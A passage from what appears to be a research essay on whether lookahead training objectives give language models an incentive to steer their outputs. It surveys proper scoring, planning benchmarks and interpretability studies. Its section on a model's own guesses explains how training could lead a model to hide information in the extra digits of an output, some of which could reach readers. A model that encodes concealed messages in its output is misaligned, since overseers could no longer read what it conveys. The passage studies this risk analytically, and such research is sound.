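Now suppose the network's first token is kept, someone continues the text from it by the same rule as before, and training scores only the second token. The expected loss is two bits times the probability of A, which is 1.2 bits for the honest network and 0.2 for the one that favours B. Always writing B would bring the loss to zero. This pressure towards B comes from the second term of the gradient, which appears because the continuation now depends on what the network wrote, even though training still scores only one token, just two places ahead.

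A mixed scheme shows roughly how strong this pressure could be. Suppose training scored the first token against the corpus and the second on a continuation the network generated, with equal weight. The network would then minimize its total loss by giving B a probability of about 69%, well above its true share. The first-token loss would limit the steering but not prevent it.

The method used to generate text can produce a similar bias even if training does not. In the example, the most probable pair starts with B, because that pair has a probability of 40% and each of the four pairs that start with A has only 15%. Software that searches for the most probable pair will therefore always write B first, even if the model's probabilities are accurate, while software that takes the most probable token one at a time will start with A. Someone who finds that a model's outputs favour predictable continuations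 should check how the software chose those outputs before attributing the bias to the model.

### Why more targets leave the best prediction unchanged

The example reflects a general property of these losses. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The logarithmic loss is proper, because when the truth is $P$ and the forecast is $Q$, the expected loss equals the entropy of $P$ plus the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q)$, which is zero when $Q=P$ and positive otherwise. For two tokens, $X$ and then $Y$, the divergence splits:

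$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(X,Y)\,\|\,Q(X,Y)\big) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(X)\,\|\,Q(X)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y|x)\,\|\,Q(Y|x)\big)$$

The left side is the excess loss of a model that predicts the pair jointly. The right side is the sum of the excess losses of a model that predicts one token at a time. Both sides are zero under the same condition, so an ideal joint predictor and an ideal next-token predictor learn the same distribution. In the example, the network that favoured B had an excess loss of 1.08 bits, all of which came from the first term on the right.

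Some alignment researchers have defined a language model as non-myopic if it accepts a worse prediction of the next token in exchange for a lower loss over several tokens. This definition is problematic because an ideal predictor never faces that tradeoff. The best forecast for the whole passage already includes the best forecast for its first token.

The model can still behave in ways that look like steering. Suppose the prompt describes a conversation with an AI that never says anything offensive, and the AI must open its reply with one of two neutral words, one of which usually leads to an insult. A good predictor gives that word a low probability because it rarely occurs in conversations that fit the description. The same effect occurs with A and B. If the prompt shows that B's usual successor is coming, the correct forecast for the first token moves from 40% B to 100% B. In both cases,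 the model infers the next token from information in the prompt about how the text continues, but an observer who saw only the outputs might well think it was avoiding an outcome.

### The value of continuations

The proper-scoring argument implies that an ideal next-token predictor takes the future into account, but it doesn't identify where in the model this happens. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) worked this out in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* by comparing two ways of defining the probability of a text. An energy-based model gives each complete text a score $R$ and makes its probability proportional to $e^R$. Lookahead is built in because the score covers the whole text. A language model has only local scores $q(s,y)$, one for each possible next token $y$ after the text so far, $s$.

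Blondel and colleagues split $R$ into contributions $r(s,y)$ from the individual tokens and showed that the two models define the same distribution exactly when

$$q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V(s\,y), \qquad V(s) = \ln\sum_{y'} e^{q(s,y')}$$

Here $s\,y$ is the text with $y$ added, and $q$ equals $r$ for the token that ends the text. $V$ sums over every token that could come next, and each score in that sum contains its own $V$, and so on to the end of the text. An ideal score for the next token therefore includes a value for all its possible continuations.

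Suppose the four texts that start with A each have a weight $e^R$ of 15, the text that starts with B has a weight of 40, and the whole score is assigned to the second token. Then $V$ is $\ln(15+15+15+15)=\ln 60$ after A and $\ln 40$ after B. These values become the scores of the first token, so A gets 60%, even though each text that starts with A is less likely than the one that starts with B. $V$ would be the same if A had eight successors with a weight of 7.5 each, because it measures the total weight of what can follow. Being easy to predict doesn't raise a future's value.

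The word comes from reinforcement learning, where this equation describes an agent that maximises reward plus the randomness of its choices. There, $r$ is the agent's reward and $V$ is its expected future return, including that randomness. When Blondel and colleagues fit such a model to texts, the reward is whatever function makes the observed texts the agent's best behaviour. Any distribution that gives every text some probability has a function of this kind, including the distribution of a fair coin's tosses. Because the description fits every such predictor, it can't be evidence that a particular one, even a perfect one, has a stake in later tokens. By contrast, when developers choose the reward themselves, as they do in reinforcement learning, $V$ measures the reward still to come.

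Blondel and colleagues also proved that next-token training and training on whole-text scores have the same lowest possible loss. They checked this on synthetic languages small enough for a computer to sum over every possible text. The two kinds of model converged to the same loss, and the researchers were surprised that they stayed close throughout training.

Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the proof assumes the network can represent any function and that training finds the best one. Real networks satisfy neither assumption. Computing $V$ explicitly would require summing over a number of continuations that grows exponentially with their length, and a next-token network has to approximate that sum from the prefix alone. Small errors can also add up. If the local scores are off by at most $\varepsilon$, the paper bounds the divergence between the two distributions by $2T\varepsilon$,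 where $T$ is the maximum length. With an error of 0.01 and a thousand tokens, the bound is 20, which guarantees very little.

Blondel and colleagues disagree with researchers who blame teacher forcing itself for planning failures. They argue that the objective has the right optimum but that this optimum is hard to reach. If so, this explains fairly well what foresight objectives are for. Extra heads, known endings and hidden tokens give training other ways to learn the information that $V$ requires, without changing the ideal next-token forecast. That would improve planning capability without adding a training incentive to steer.

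### What limited capacity changes

A network with limited capacity may have to give up some accuracy on the next token to gain accuracy on later ones. The AI researcher David Krueger asked whether this would happen even with infinite capacity, and Oesterheld answered that it would not.

He had already described a toy model that separates this trade-off from steering. The data are triplets $(x, z_1, z_2)$, and the model must predict $z_1$ from $x$ and then $z_2$ from $x$ and $z_1$. It has three parts. An encoder $f$ turns $x$ into an internal representation, $g_1$ predicts $z_1$ from that representation, and $g_2$ predicts $z_2$ from the representation and the true $z_1$. The total loss is

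$$\ell\big(z_1,\,g_1(f(x))\big)+\ell\big(z_2,\,g_2(f(x),z_1)\big)$$

The parameters of $g_1$ appear only in the first term and those of $g_2$ only in the second. The encoder's parameters appear in both, because encoding $x$ once takes less computation than encoding it twice.

Let $x$ record the results of two coin flips. The first coin lands heads 90% of the time and the second is fair. Let $z_1$ repeat the first result and $z_2$ the second, and suppose $f$ can pass on only one bit. Training on $z_1$ alone would make $f$ pass on the first result, which would reduce the loss on $z_1$ to zero. If training counts both predictions, passing on the first result leaves a loss of one bit on $z_2$, while passing on the second leaves a loss of only 0.47 bits on $z_1$. Training on both therefore makes $f$ pass on the second result, and $g_1$ must predict $z_1$ without knowing the first.

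In that position, $g_1$ predicts heads with 90% probability every time, which is vaguer than it could have been but still matches how often heads comes up. If we changed the data so that tails on the first coin always came with a trivial $z_2$, the encoder still couldn't lower the loss by getting $g_1$ to predict more tails, because $g_2$ receives the coin's real result. Oesterheld draws the same conclusion for data in which one value of $z_1$ makes $z_2$ certain and the other makes it complicated. The encoder will trade accuracy on $z_1$ against accuracy on $z_2$, but steering toward the easier value doesn't lower the loss.

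In a transformer, the computations at earlier positions act as the encoder, because losses on later tokens adjust them too. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024) explains pre-caching this way. Multi-token prediction gives later tokens more weight in the trade-off, so a small network may well lose some accuracy on the next token. That drop in accuracy would be a sign of crowding, and we shouldn't read it as evidence that the network prefers some futures to others.

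### When a model's own guess feeds its next prediction

In the other example, Oesterheld asks whether $g_1$ might hide a message to $g_2$ in its output. Let $z_1$ be the $x$-th Fibonacci number and $z_2$ the next one. For $x=10$, these are 55 and 89. Suppose $g_1$ is large enough to compute these numbers and $g_2$ is not, though it can add. Then $g_1$ could output 55.0000000000034, with the preceding Fibonacci number, 34, in the decimals. $g_2$ could add 34 and 55 to get 89, because each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it.

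Teacher forcing rules this out because $g_2$ receives a plain 55. Even if $g_2$ received the output of $g_1$, training $g_1$ only for accuracy on $z_1$ would remove the extra digits, because they make its prediction of $z_1$ less accurate.

The exception arises when the model's own prediction, $\hat z_1=g_1(f(x))$, goes into $g_2$ and the gradient of the later loss flows back through it. The update then contains the product

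$$\frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial \hat z_1}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat z_1}{\partial\theta}$$

where $\ell_2$ is the loss on $z_2$. Under teacher forcing this product doesn't exist, and a stop-gradient sets its second factor to zero. Otherwise, training changes the earlier output so that it helps the later prediction. In Oesterheld's description, the encoder comes under pressure to trick $g_1$ into calculations that are useful for $z_2$. If the later loss also updates $g_1$ itself, the hidden digits become a strategy that training can reinforce.

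This is an exception to the claim that training never shapes an output for the sake of something later. It doesn't give the model a stake in which tokens come, because $z_2$ is fixed by the data. The earlier output can make $z_2$ easier to work out, but it can't replace it with an easier answer. The A and B example distinguishes these two effects. The table gives the expected loss on the second token, assuming the best possible prediction from the available input.

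| First token in the input | Second token in the score | Loss if the network gives B 40% | Loss if it gives B 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the text | From the text | 1.2 bits | 1.2 bits |
| The network's own draw | From the text | 2.17 bits | 2.17 bits |
| The network's own draw | A continuation of that draw | 1.2 bits | 0.2 bits |

In the middle row, the network's draw has no connection with the real text, so the network does best to ignore it, and favouring B achieves nothing. Whoever continues the text responds to the network's choice only in the last row.

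Latent lookahead meets both of Oesterheld's conditions, because Noci and colleagues feed hidden states back in as input and let gradients pass through them. Later losses therefore shape the earlier states, which may come to carry whatever helps with later steps, much like the digits after 55. One of their comparison models runs the same number of steps but has a target only for the last state, so training shapes the other states purely by how much they help the last one.

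In the full method, every state must also predict a true token. On a small Sudoku, Noci and colleagues decoded the first appended state, from which the software draws the next visible token. Its probabilities moved towards the correct digit as the network added steps. The puzzle's solution determines that digit, even if another digit would have made the remaining cells easier to predict. This pressure acts on internal states, and we should expect it to improve lookahead.

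Without its stop-gradient, next-latent prediction would come closest of these losses to steering, because training would reward the network for making its hidden states easy to predict. But the network would only simplify its own representations, and the text would be as hard to predict as before.

Standard masked diffusion has no such pathway in training, but its developers have a reason to want one. *MDPO* (2025) describes a gap between training, where the network fills blanks in real text, and inference, where it generates from its own guesses. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) points out that the network can't correct those guesses later. Developers might try to close the gap by letting the network fill some blanks during training and scoring its remaining predictions against the original text.

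The effect depends on how the software feeds the guesses back in. If it samples actual tokens, ordinary gradients don't pass through the sampling step, and the network only learns to predict real text from a partly wrong context (the middle row of the table). The loss is then no longer proper for the pair, because the best second prediction ignores the first token. In 48% of cases, a network trained only in this way on A and B would write a pair that never occurs in the data.

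If the software instead feeds back the network's probabilities, which are continuous, gradients can pass through them and Oesterheld's exception applies in full. Early guesses would then have to both answer the current round and carry information to later ones. Because diffusion models output their guesses, some of the hidden digits could end up in the text that people read. Training pressure on internal states would then be affecting the output, and developers would have good reason to check for this. But the original text would still supply every target, so changing what readers do next would not reduce the network's loss.

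## How much planning ability do these losses add on tasks that need it?

Foresight objectives don't change the ideal next-token prediction, so any planning ability they add must come from helping real networks approximate it better. Researchers have mostly tested this on puzzles in which the first token of the answer depends on the last.

### A path with one hard step

The best-known of these puzzles comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. In their star graph, several arms lead away from a central node, and the network must write the path from the centre to the end of one arm. Here is a small one:

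```
        9 → 2 → 7
      ↗
    4
      ↘
        1 → 6 → 3
```

The network receives the edges as a shuffled list, followed by the start and the goal:

> 9→2, 1→6, 4→1, 2→7, 6→3, 4→9; start 4, goal 3

The correct answer is 4, 1, 6, 3, and only the first step is hard. Edges lead from 4 to both 1 and 9, and neither edge shows which arm ends at 3. Someone solving this by hand would probably work backwards from 3. The edge into 3 comes from 6, and the edge into 6 comes from 1, so the first step must be to 1.

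Teacher forcing makes the other steps trivial. When the network has to predict 6, it has already received the correct previous node, 1, and only one edge leaves 1. When it has to predict 3, it has already received 6. It can get both right by following edges, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

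A network that follows edges perfectly but guesses the first step has a low average loss, even though it reaches the goal only half the time. Its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on the first step and zero afterwards, which averages 0.23 over the three predicted tokens. With arms of twenty nodes, the average falls to 0.04.

Learning to plan from the remaining loss on the first step is possible in principle, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that it is very hard, because that step depends on a chain of backward lookups. If any lookup is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so a partial solution doesn't lower the loss. With four lookups and ten candidate operations for each, the network would have to find the right combination among 10,000, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the arm. Hu and colleagues similarly prove that once a network has perfected the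 cheat, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity, which means telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Parity is notoriously difficult to learn by gradient training, since a network that tracks all but one of the bits does no better than chance.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, a network of a different design, on up to 200,000 graphs. The networks fitted their training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked the right arm about as often as random guessing would. When given a random first step, they nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

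Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this failure from the more familiar complaint that small errors accumulate as a model generates text. A model that makes those errors may still have learned a good plan, but the networks trained on the star graph never learned the first step, so they had no plan to execute.

Two changes to the training helped. The first reversed the answer to 3, 6, 1, 4, which made every step a single lookup, and even networks trained from scratch could then solve the task. The second, called "teacherless" training, replaced the true path in the input with copies of a dummy token, so the network had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. Networks trained this way usually couldn't fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new examples. They learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

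In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), Arvid Frydenlund treats the Clever Hans account as a hypothesis. He counts the teacherless results as evidence for it, even though the method did not work consistently. Five months later, in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), he still called it an open question whether a left-to-right model could learn the path-star task through teacher forcing.

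### Adding one more token

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with parallel heads on graphs with two arms of five nodes. With next-token prediction, accuracy stayed at chance level, 50%, however much data they used. With two-token prediction, it reached 100% with half a million examples. All the networks generated their answers with the first head alone, so the gain came from the shared trunk.

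The small graph above suggests that extra heads may give the trunk easier versions of the problem it has to solve for the first step. After "4", the second head must predict 6. No single edge leads from 4 to 6, so the cheat is unavailable, but 6 is closer to the goal than 1 is, so finding it takes one fewer backward lookup. A third head would have to predict 3, which it could copy from the prompt.

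Blocking the cheat can't be the whole benefit of multi-token prediction. Huang and colleagues tested it on a binary tree in which every node along the path branches, so the previous node never determines the next one. On this task, next-token training did improve with more data and larger networks, but multi-token prediction remained ahead in most settings, especially when data or parameters were scarce. The tree probably also helps next-token training learn in stages, because the last choice requires only recognizing the goal and each earlier choice requires looking one step further.

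They then tried two harder puzzles. In 3-SAT, the network receives a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each, and must assign true or false to the variables so that every clause is satisfied. In Countdown, it must combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Tokens predicted in training | 3-SAT | Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
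| 1 | 10.4 | 60.3 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 60.4 |
| 3 | 69.5 | 63.2 |
| 4 | 63.1 | 62.1 |
| 5 | 82.8 | 62.8 |
| 6 | 82.0 | 63.2 |
| 7 | 87.5 | 64.9 |

On 3-SAT, adding the loss turns a network that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. On Countdown, seven tokens add less than five percentage points, and a second token adds almost nothing. These results give little basis for predicting the effect on a third puzzle.

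### How the network works backwards

Huang and colleagues also derived a mechanism for the smallest star graph, with two arms and three nodes on each path. Their example input is

> 3 7, 6 0, 7 2, 3 6, 0 3

The first four pairs are edges, and the last pair gives the goal, 0, followed by the start, 3. The answer is 3, 6, 0, so the network must first output 6, and two layers of attention are enough to do this.

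In the first layer, each position attends to the token immediately before it and copies it. The final position, which holds the start, copies the goal, 0, and the 0 in the edge "6 0" copies the 6. In the second layer, the final position attends to the matching 0 in "6 0" and copies the 6 stored there, so the network has traced one edge backwards from the goal.

A next-token network of the same size could also represent this circuit, but training doesn't produce it. At the start of training, the second layer attends equally to all positions, so the loss on the path's first step pushes the first layer to attend to positions in the edge list that might hold the answer. The token just before the final position is the goal, which is never the right first step, so updates reduce attention to it, even though the circuit needs that attention.

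The second head changes this because, in the simplified network, it reads the first layer directly. It is trained to predict the token two positions ahead, which is the goal. The goal is always just before the final position, so the first layer soon learns to attend to that position. The second layer then only has to solve a matching problem. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling because the extra loss reaches the first layer without passing through an untrained second layer.

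The proof depends on strong simplifications. It fixes some of the weights in advance and trains the layers one after the other. Similar attention patterns also appeared in a standard eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms of five nodes, which makes it more likely that the mechanism matters outside the proof. The most telling detail for the dispute about incentives is that, in the three-node case, the second head learns to copy a goal that the prompt already contains. This easy extra task builds a component the network needs for planning, so the network learns to plan without any update rewarding it for causing an outcome.

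### Larger graphs, Sudoku and mazes

The Belief State Transformer solved every star graph that Hu and colleagues gave it: two arms of five nodes, five arms of five, and two arms of twenty. Its ending input was left empty when it generated the paths. Next-token training never beat chance. Training a standard transformer with intermediate nodes as extra goals didn't help much, and neither did moving the middle of the sequence to its end.

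Hu and colleagues also report that "multi-token prediction" solved the smallest graph and failed on both larger ones. The name is misleading because this baseline is the teacherless method, which predicts the whole path at once. Its failure is weak evidence about parallel heads, which keep the ordinary next-token loss and add to it.

Removing either the backward encoder or the previous-token loss brought the Belief State Transformer back to chance. With both in place, the previous-token head must predict 1 from the start of the path and the ending "6, 3", and 6 if the ending is only "3". The forward encoder's vector therefore has to contain the edges needed for these predictions, and the next-token head can work out the first step from the same information.

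Noci and colleagues tested latent lookahead in two-layer networks on Sudoku, mazes and ProsQA, a task in which the network must decide which of two nodes can be reached from a starting node. One baseline inserted the same number of meaningless pause tokens before the answer, which gives the network more room to compute but no targets for the intermediate steps. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

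| Training | Sudoku 4×4 | Sudoku 9×9 | ProsQA | Maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token prediction | 78.0 | 12.5 | 80.5 | 18.5 |
| Pause tokens | 86.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 19.5 |
| Latent lookahead | 93.5 | 35.5 | 91.8 | 21.5 |

The clearest gain is on full-sized Sudoku, where pause tokens didn't help at all. The improvement on mazes is three percentage points, or six more solved out of the 200 in the test set, which could easily be noise.

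On small Sudokus, latent lookahead with fifteen passes through two layers solved 89%, while a 32-layer next-token network using a similar amount of computation solved 80%. Running the same extra steps without targets for the intermediate ones also beat next-token prediction, but by less than the full method, so both the extra computation and the future tokens used as targets contributed.

### Filling in the easy steps first

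Masked diffusion had produced larger gains on similar puzzles two years earlier. *Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared it with autoregressive models, which write from left to right. On Countdown with four numbers, the diffusion model solved 91.5% of the problems and an autoregressive model of the same size solved 45.8%. On Sudoku, the scores were 100% and 20.7%. A much larger autoregressive model, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on the same puzzles, did only modestly better, solving 51.1% of the Countdown problems and 32.9% of the Sudokus. The diffusion model that solved every Sudoku had only 6 million parameters.

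Ye and colleagues also modified the diffusion loss to put more weight on hard tokens, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Earlier diffusion models of the same size reached between 73% and 87% on the Countdown task without this change.

The errors on Countdown show how an autoregressive model fails when it can't plan. Given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and the target 87, the model wrote

> 51−40=11, 16×4=64, 11+64=87

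The first two equations are correct, but the last should equal 75. The model got 0.2% of first equations, 7.2% of second equations and 48.9% of third equations wrong. Ye and colleagues call this "the regretful compromise", as if the model had realised too late that it couldn't reach the target. Imitation is a simpler explanation. Every solution in the training data ends with the target, so a good imitator would give 87 a high probability in the last position whatever came before, including a bad first step. The false equation is therefore weak evidence that the model wanted to reach 87.

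In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) returned to the star graph to find out where the advantage comes from, and tracked the order in which a diffusion model fills the blanks. In the example above, it would start with 3, which it can copy from the prompt, then fill in 6 and then 1. Each blank takes a single backward lookup, and no hard choice remains when the model reaches 4. An autoregressive model has to write the 1 first, so it must do the whole chain of lookups internally.

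Three variants of the task support the explanation that the diffusion model's advantage on the original task came from its freedom to choose the order in which it predicts tokens. In the first, both kinds of model wrote the path backwards. In the second, both had to predict only the first step, which leaves a diffusion model no later tokens to start from. In the third, the prompt already contained the first step. In all three variants, the two kinds of model needed about the same number of training examples.

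The diffusion model can also adapt the order in which it fills in a path. Trainin and colleagues built a graph with a difficult choice at each end and specified a node in the middle of the path, and the model worked outwards from the middle. But filling several blanks at once made it less accurate. On paths of twenty nodes, accuracy per node fell from almost 100% when it filled one or two blanks at a time to 76% with four and 36% with eight.

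Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models found an efficient shortcut rather than learning to look ahead. That is fair if looking ahead means computing the whole chain before writing anything, but this standard may be too strict for judging planning capability. A system that establishes the later steps and uses them to choose the earlier ones is planning, even if it does some of the computation while writing.

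The order of filling doesn't account for all of the benefit either. When Ye and colleagues had their model fill in a whole Countdown solution in one round, it still solved 75% of the four-number problems. Much of the benefit on that task must already be in the trained network.

### When confidence picks the wrong order

Starting with the easy blanks works only if the model can tell which ones are easy. Most software uses the model's confidence to judge this, and *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) shows that confidence can mislead. In the sum 1996 + 2005, for example, the last column produces a carry, and the two middle columns, which each add up to nine, pass it on, so the first digit of the answer is 4. A model that looks only at the first few columns might confidently fill in 3.

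Long runs of nines are rare in random additions, so a model that checks only the neighbouring columns is nearly always right. Kim and No trained small diffusion models on 32-digit sums and tested them on sums in which the carry had to travel through at least 28 columns. A model trained with ordinary random masking solved 99.2% of these when it filled in the digits it was most confident about first, and 100% when the software made it work from right to left. LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, showed the same fault, failing on 8.5% of such sums in confidence order and on none from right to left.

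Training that favours the confident order lowered accuracy on sums with long carries. PUMA uses the model's confidence to choose which blanks in the training examples to fill with the true tokens. Accuracy on these sums dropped to 90.8% with PUMA, but returned to 100% when the software worked from right to left. PAPL increases the loss weight of tokens that the model already predicts well. The model trained with it solved 2.6% of these sums, and working from right to left raised that only to 3.0%. Both models got 99.9% of ordinary additions right.

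A network normally has no influence on which blanks it is trained to fill, but with PUMA its early habits affect the selection, and in this case that reinforced a bad habit. The true answer still supplies every token, so the network can't change the result of a sum.

Mazes gave similar results. The model had to mark the cells on the only route from start to goal, and a model that uses only nearby cells can mistake a long corridor for a side passage. On mazes with corridors of at least 60 cells, the model trained with random masking solved 93%, the PUMA model 67.5% and the PAPL model 56%. Using a reference order that rules out dead ends first raised all three to at least 98.5%. On mazes with somewhat shorter corridors, however, the randomly masked model did slightly better with its own order than with the reference order.

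### What a better order does for an autoregressive model

If order matters this much, an autoregressive model should also improve when it is given a good order. Jaeyeon Kim, Kulin Shah and colleagues (2025) found this with Sudoku in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*. Their autoregressive model solved 9.7% of the puzzles without guidance on the order of the cells, and 87.2% when it had learned from a good solving order. Both versions were trained with teacher forcing. We can't subtract these figures from those of Ye and colleagues, who used different puzzles, but they make it hard to attribute the whole gap on Sudoku to next-token prediction.

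Autoregressive models can learn the star graph even in its original order. Trainin and colleagues trained models that did so in most settings, using up to 50 million different examples. Their models failed to converge when the loss covered only the path, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's work, but most succeeded when it also covered the graph description, as in ordinary pretraining. The models first learned single edges, stayed on a plateau for a long time, and then learned the longer chains quite suddenly.

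This largely answers Frydenlund's open question, and it limits what the hardness arguments can establish. Those arguments rest on the assumption that, once the network has learned to follow edges, the first step supplies the only useful signal. Scoring the rest of the text apparently supplies other useful signals. The foresight objectives still have a large advantage, since two-token prediction needed only half a million examples on its small graph. But the advantage is in how easily training finds a solution and in whether the model can use information already in the prompt. The evidence also comes mainly from small networks, each trained on a single kind of puzzle.

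In all these puzzles, the prompt gives the goal or the rules that a solution must satisfy. If the prompt in the first example had named 7 instead of 3, a successful network would have written 4, 9, 2, 7 just as readily. The experimenters also number the nodes at random in each graph, so no destination comes up consistently enough for the network to learn to favour it. None of these experiments tests for a preference over outcomes. Such a test would have to leave the goal open and check whether the network produced some endings more often than they appeared in its training texts.

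## How much of the gain appears in ordinary text and in large models?

A model needs lookahead to solve puzzles like the star graph, but it can continue most sentences quite well without it. Next-token training alone also rewards some pre-caching. To judge what foresight objectives add in ordinary text, we first need to know how much pre-caching a network does without them.

### Blocking the reward for preparation

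*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine, 2024) introduced a way to measure this. Other researchers had shown that a network's hidden state at one position often contains information about tokens several places later. Pre-caching would explain this, but so would what the paper calls breadcrumbs, where the features that help with the present token happen to help with later ones too, so the network computes useful information for later tokens without any pressure to prepare it.

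To separate the two, suppose the network uses its own copy of the parameters, $\theta_i$, at each position $i$, and let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$. The gradient of the total loss is then a double sum:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{j}\;\sum_{i\le j}\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The terms with $i=j$ improve a position's computations for its own prediction, while those with $i<j$ improve them for later predictions. Only the $i<j$ terms can reward pre-caching, and Wu, Morris and Levine deleted them. Later positions could still read the earlier hidden states and learn how to use them, but errors at later positions no longer changed how earlier positions computed those states.

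The first test used an artificial task that should require pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer network receives a random number $x$ and a switch. If the switch is off, the network must return $x$. If it is on, the network must return the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Computing each sine when its number arrives doesn't help with the answer at that position, but the network is too small to compute all ten at the last moment. With ordinary training, the normalised loss was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the switch was on. With gradients from later positions blocked, the loss was between 0.97 and 1.26. A network that always answers zero would score 1.26.

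In one version, the switch was on only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the sines were never needed. The network still learned to compute them. Training reinforces preparation that is usually wasted, provided it lowers the average loss.

The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, was trained on web passages of 64 tokens and had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with blocking. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the blocked model still got about 94% of the benefit of context. At this size, most of the useful information seems to be breadcrumbs.

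They also tested how much preparing for later tokens worsens the prediction of the current one. They gave a second network the earlier hidden states of the normally trained GPT-2 and trained it to predict only the current token. It reached a loss of 3.26, an improvement of just 0.02. The trade-off in a shared encoder is therefore real but tiny in this model.

In the Pythia family of models, the gap between normal and blocked training widened with model size, from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion, the largest tested. This suggests that larger models pre-cache more, though the comparison isn't as clean as the one with GPT-2. The Pythia runs started from pretrained models because the dataset was too small to train the larger ones from scratch, so some of the gap may reflect how well a short period of blocked training can repair a model that had already learned to rely on pre-caching.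 Both experiments used passages of 64 tokens, so neither could detect preparation for something several pages later.

### What the prefix reveals about later tokens

Blocking gradients shows how much next-token training depends on preparation, but it doesn't show whether multi-token training produces more preparation. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of training directly, using networks built like the smallest GPT-3.

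They had a trained network read the beginning of a text and continue it. They collected the hidden states from the beginning, in every layer below the last, and the final hidden state used to produce each new token. If the hidden states from the beginning contain a lot of information about the final state ten tokens later, the network had already computed something relevant to that later token.

Hidden states contain too many numbers for a reliable estimate of mutual information, so the researchers compressed them. They trained an encoder to replace each set of states with one code from a fixed list, and a decoder to reconstruct the states from the code. They then estimated mutual information by counting how often each code for the beginning occurred with each code for a later token. They divided each estimate by the largest one in the same comparison, so the measure shows how quickly information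 about later tokens fades but can't serve as a total score for planning.

On sentences from an artificial grammar, the measure fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. Multi-token training slowed the decline only slightly. On a path-finding task, the information lasted much longer under both kinds of training. For short paths, the beginning contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as we would expect if the network worked backwards from the goal.

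On longer paths, the network trained with multi-token prediction found 85% of the routes, while the next-token network found 60%. Multi-token training also spread information a little more evenly over the steps. On short paths, the multi-token network did slightly worse, at 88% against 92%. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the two losses produce no consistent difference in planning, and that the horizon depends mainly on the task. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it doesn't quite extend to ordinary text, because the group trained a model on web pages only with next-token prediction. They used that model to study where information about the next token is located.

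### Why a model can plan a rhyme and not a parity

Studies seem to disagree about how far ahead larger released models plan. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found planning in all 23 open-weight models they tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The models' main task was to complete a rhyming couplet. The researchers averaged a model's internal activity over many first lines with one rhyme, then subtracted this from the average for another rhyme. Adding the difference to the model's activity at a single token near the end of a new first line with the first rhyme usually made the model end the second line with the other rhyme.

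That alone doesn't prove much, because the method worked in every model at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers, where it might simply make the model treat "wing" as a word ending in "-ight". The words before the rhyme are better evidence. After a first line ending in "wing", Google's Gemma2 9B wrote a second line that ended "where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "bathed in golden light", so the steering changed the whole phrase.

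Maar and colleagues then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in that word again. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, although it no longer had anything to rhyme with. The earlier words in the second line must already have been leading towards the rhyme.

The same thing happened with answers to questions. When the researchers steered a model at the question mark from an answer like "eye" to one like "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. This is the same choice of article as in the sentence about the keeper and the orangutan, and the shift appeared in all 23 models. The effects were weaker in small models, and generally stronger in models given further training than in base models.

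Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, used a stricter test and got less clear results. They looked for an internal feature that corresponds to a particular later token. A feature passed only if suppressing it early removed the later token from the text and also changed the next token and at least one of those in between. Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google, finished a couplet about a carrot with "habit", but no feature passed the test. The features for "habit" mattered only at the final step, so the model had apparently improvised the rhyme.

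The model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for this "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma several tokens earlier. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. The two studies of rhyme may be compatible, because a small model could prepare a sound early and choose the word only at the end, which would count as improvisation under the stricter test.

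In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on their twelve tasks. For each layer, they trained a small network to use a single hidden state to predict later tokens, the length of the reasoning and the final answer.

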